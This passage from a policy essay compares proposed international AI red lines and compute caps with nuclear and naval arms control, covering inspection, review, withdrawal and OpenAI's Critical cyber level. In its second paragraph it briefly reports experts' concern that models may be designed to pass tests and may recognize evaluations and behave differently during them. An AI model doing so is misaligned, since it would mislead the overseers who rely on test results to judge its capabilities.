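Naval architects could calculate a cruiser's weight before construction began, so they could design to the 10,000-ton limit. AI developers learn what a model can do mostly by testing it after training, so they cannot aim for a capability just inside a red line and are more likely to cross it by accident. They can, however, stay just under a compute threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by stopping a training run at 9.9×10<sup>23</sup>.

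Developers might also design models to pass the test. Experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried about gaming and about *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognize a test and behave differently during it. They regarded test scores as evidence that a capability exists, but as poor evidence of how likely it is to cause harm. If a test missed a capability, everyone could believe that the model was below the limit. The uncertainty about the yields of Soviet nuclear tests was smaller and easier to study, yet it still caused years of accusations.

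Software is also far easier to copy than a weapon. Russia and the United States could verify cuts by watching crews destroy missiles, but nobody can be sure of having destroyed every copy of a model once its parameters are public. The draft accepts that people will keep using models that developers have already released. A red line can therefore prevent a new capability much more easily than it can remove an existing one.

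The standard of success also differs. The NPT can count as an achievement because it helped keep the number of nuclear powers low, but those who believe that a single superintelligence could end humanity cannot accept even one failure. On that view, the number of permitted models developers build matters less than whether any of them makes the last step to superintelligence easy.

Finally, AI companies already want larger models because they compete for customers, so a ceiling is unlikely to create that desire. But companies would probably use it to legitimize models below the limit, by telling regulators and customers that a model must be acceptable because it meets the international standard.

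### OpenAI's Critical level

After 16 AI developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, many published their own frameworks that define dangerous levels of capability and the measures each level requires. OpenAI's framework, for example, includes a "Critical" level for cyberattacks.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, and it paused whatever internal work on the model did not meet stronger controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model at the Critical level, and it began releasing the model two days later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full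 cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

The line led to a pause and a restricted release, but it worked as a threshold for stricter rules and did not prevent the capability from existing. OpenAI wrote the definition, ran the assessment and chose the restrictions. An international red line on the same capability would have raised questions such as whether OpenAI had to delete the model and who would check. Because the line was its own, the company could settle these questions itself.

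Jackson and colleagues point out that most such thresholds are qualitative. The phrase "meaningful uplift", used of help with biological weapons, describes a reasonable concern, but an inspector cannot tell from it where the limit is. California's law on advanced AI is more specific about the harm, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but it is still difficult to judge whether a particular model would make such an event likely.

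The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a group of scientists called the International Dialogues on AI Safety, puts the burden of proof on developers. It asks them to demonstrate that they will not cross a line, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. This would stop a company from treating a lack of evidence as permission. But if no developer could demonstrate this, the rule would amount to a ban on all advanced models.

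### Design answers and what they cost

The draft treaty already contains several remedies for the problems of earlier limits. One is the monitored zone between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Inspectors would see models approaching the ban and could test them to learn how capable models now are at a given amount of computing power. Neither the 150-kiloton limit nor the 300-kilometre limit had a comparable zone beneath it.

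This approach requires intrusive inspection. Developers would have to show their code and training data to officials from rival countries, and either the United States or China could refuse permission to anyone. Coe and Vaynman's model predicts trouble because inspectors could learn too much. The draft forbids inspectors to remove data or storage devices, but they could still remember useful ideas.

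A limit is harder to build around when it covers several quantities. The draft counts a cluster as large if either its computing capacity or its memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. This avoids the gap that Nvidia found in the American chip rule of 2022. The draft also limits training methods to an approved list. But measuring more quantities leads to more disputes, and will sometimes restrict people who have no interest in superintelligence, such as scientists running large simulations.

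A limit on AI also needs frequent revision. Under the draft, a review conference would meet every three years. At the threefold annual rate, a fixed cap would loosen by a factor of 27 between conferences. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the leading governments approved it, and either could veto it. Scher and colleagues see the veto as protection against pressure to weaken the treaty, but a government could equally use it to block the tightening of a limit that had become too loose.

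The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty had no schedule for lowering its threshold, which never came down. An AI treaty could cut its cap on training compute by two-thirds each year unless every leading government agreed otherwise. Any one of them could then keep the cap falling by vetoing a change to the schedule. But if training efficiency improved more slowly than expected, the schedule would ban harmless work, and governments might leave the treaty to escape it.

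Negotiators could also add a clause stating that the treaty does not approve anything it fails to ban. The draft partly achieves this. Its first article prohibits any activity that materially advances toward superintelligence, so a developer could not justify its work merely by staying below the compute threshold. But the draft also describes research on specific applications as "permitted and encouraged", and presents the continued use of chips as a reward for joining. Iran has relied on similar language in the NPT, which recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear technology.

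The clause would be easy to write but may achieve little. The preamble of the 1963 test ban committed its parties to seek an end to all nuclear tests, yet senators cited the treaty when they promised more tests. The clause might help most in court or in a dispute between governments, where the exact wording counts. It could also make it harder to persuade countries to join an AI treaty, since some would join mainly to secure a recognized right to use AI.

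### When to draw the line and when to lift it

Supporters of red lines reply to many of these objections that a perfect limit may come too late to work. Scher and colleagues argue that governments should set a cautious limit on computing power now and correct it later, because nobody knows how much would produce a dangerous system. Waiting would also let chips spread to more places and give governments time to build secret data centres. If a dangerous model already existed, a treaty would have to control its use as well as the training of new models, which would require much more surveillance.

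One proposal for AI is to start with transparency and build up to the full agreement in stages. It cites the 1963 test ban as an example of governments banning only what they could then verify. The test ban also shows the risk of working in stages, because the public lost interest once the fallout stopped, and 33 years passed before a complete ban opened for signature. Even so, the case for acting early is stronger for AI than it was for nuclear testing, because governments may be unable to recall a dangerous model after a single release, whereas they could still stop testing after hundreds of explosions.

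The policy researcher David Manheim raises a different objection, that limits get redrawn when no one enforces them. The United States reinterpreted the missile export rules to allow more drone sales, which supports his claim.

If sanctions and other pressure failed, the draft treaty would allow its members to sabotage or bomb a data centre that someone was using to develop superintelligence, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. Those strikes damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but inspectors then lost track of its uranium. An attack on a data centre could similarly end the inspections that the attackers had relied on to locate the chips, and a nuclear-armed country might retaliate even if it had promised not to.

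A treaty also needs rules for relaxing its limits, since safe AI could bring large benefits. Finke examined arms control and environmental agreements, including the NPT, START and the Paris climate agreement, and found that none set out conditions for ending once it had succeeded. He recommends a fixed period of restriction, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for safely resuming development. Countries could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

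Finke would set the notice period for withdrawal at four months, about the time the fastest builders have needed to complete a large data centre. His main worry is that with a longer period, a country outside the treaty could catch up while the members were still bound by it. Scher and his co-authors are more worried about members who defect, and want a full year to give the others time to disable the departing country's chips.

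Finke acknowledges that a known end date has its own danger. Companies could spend the waiting time preparing to expand, as American laboratories enlarged their staffs during the test moratorium of 1958 to 1961. They would also have a strong financial motive to meet the conditions for relaxing the limits only on paper. Finke suggests raising the compute limit in steps, so that governments could stop again if the first larger models turned out to be dangerous.
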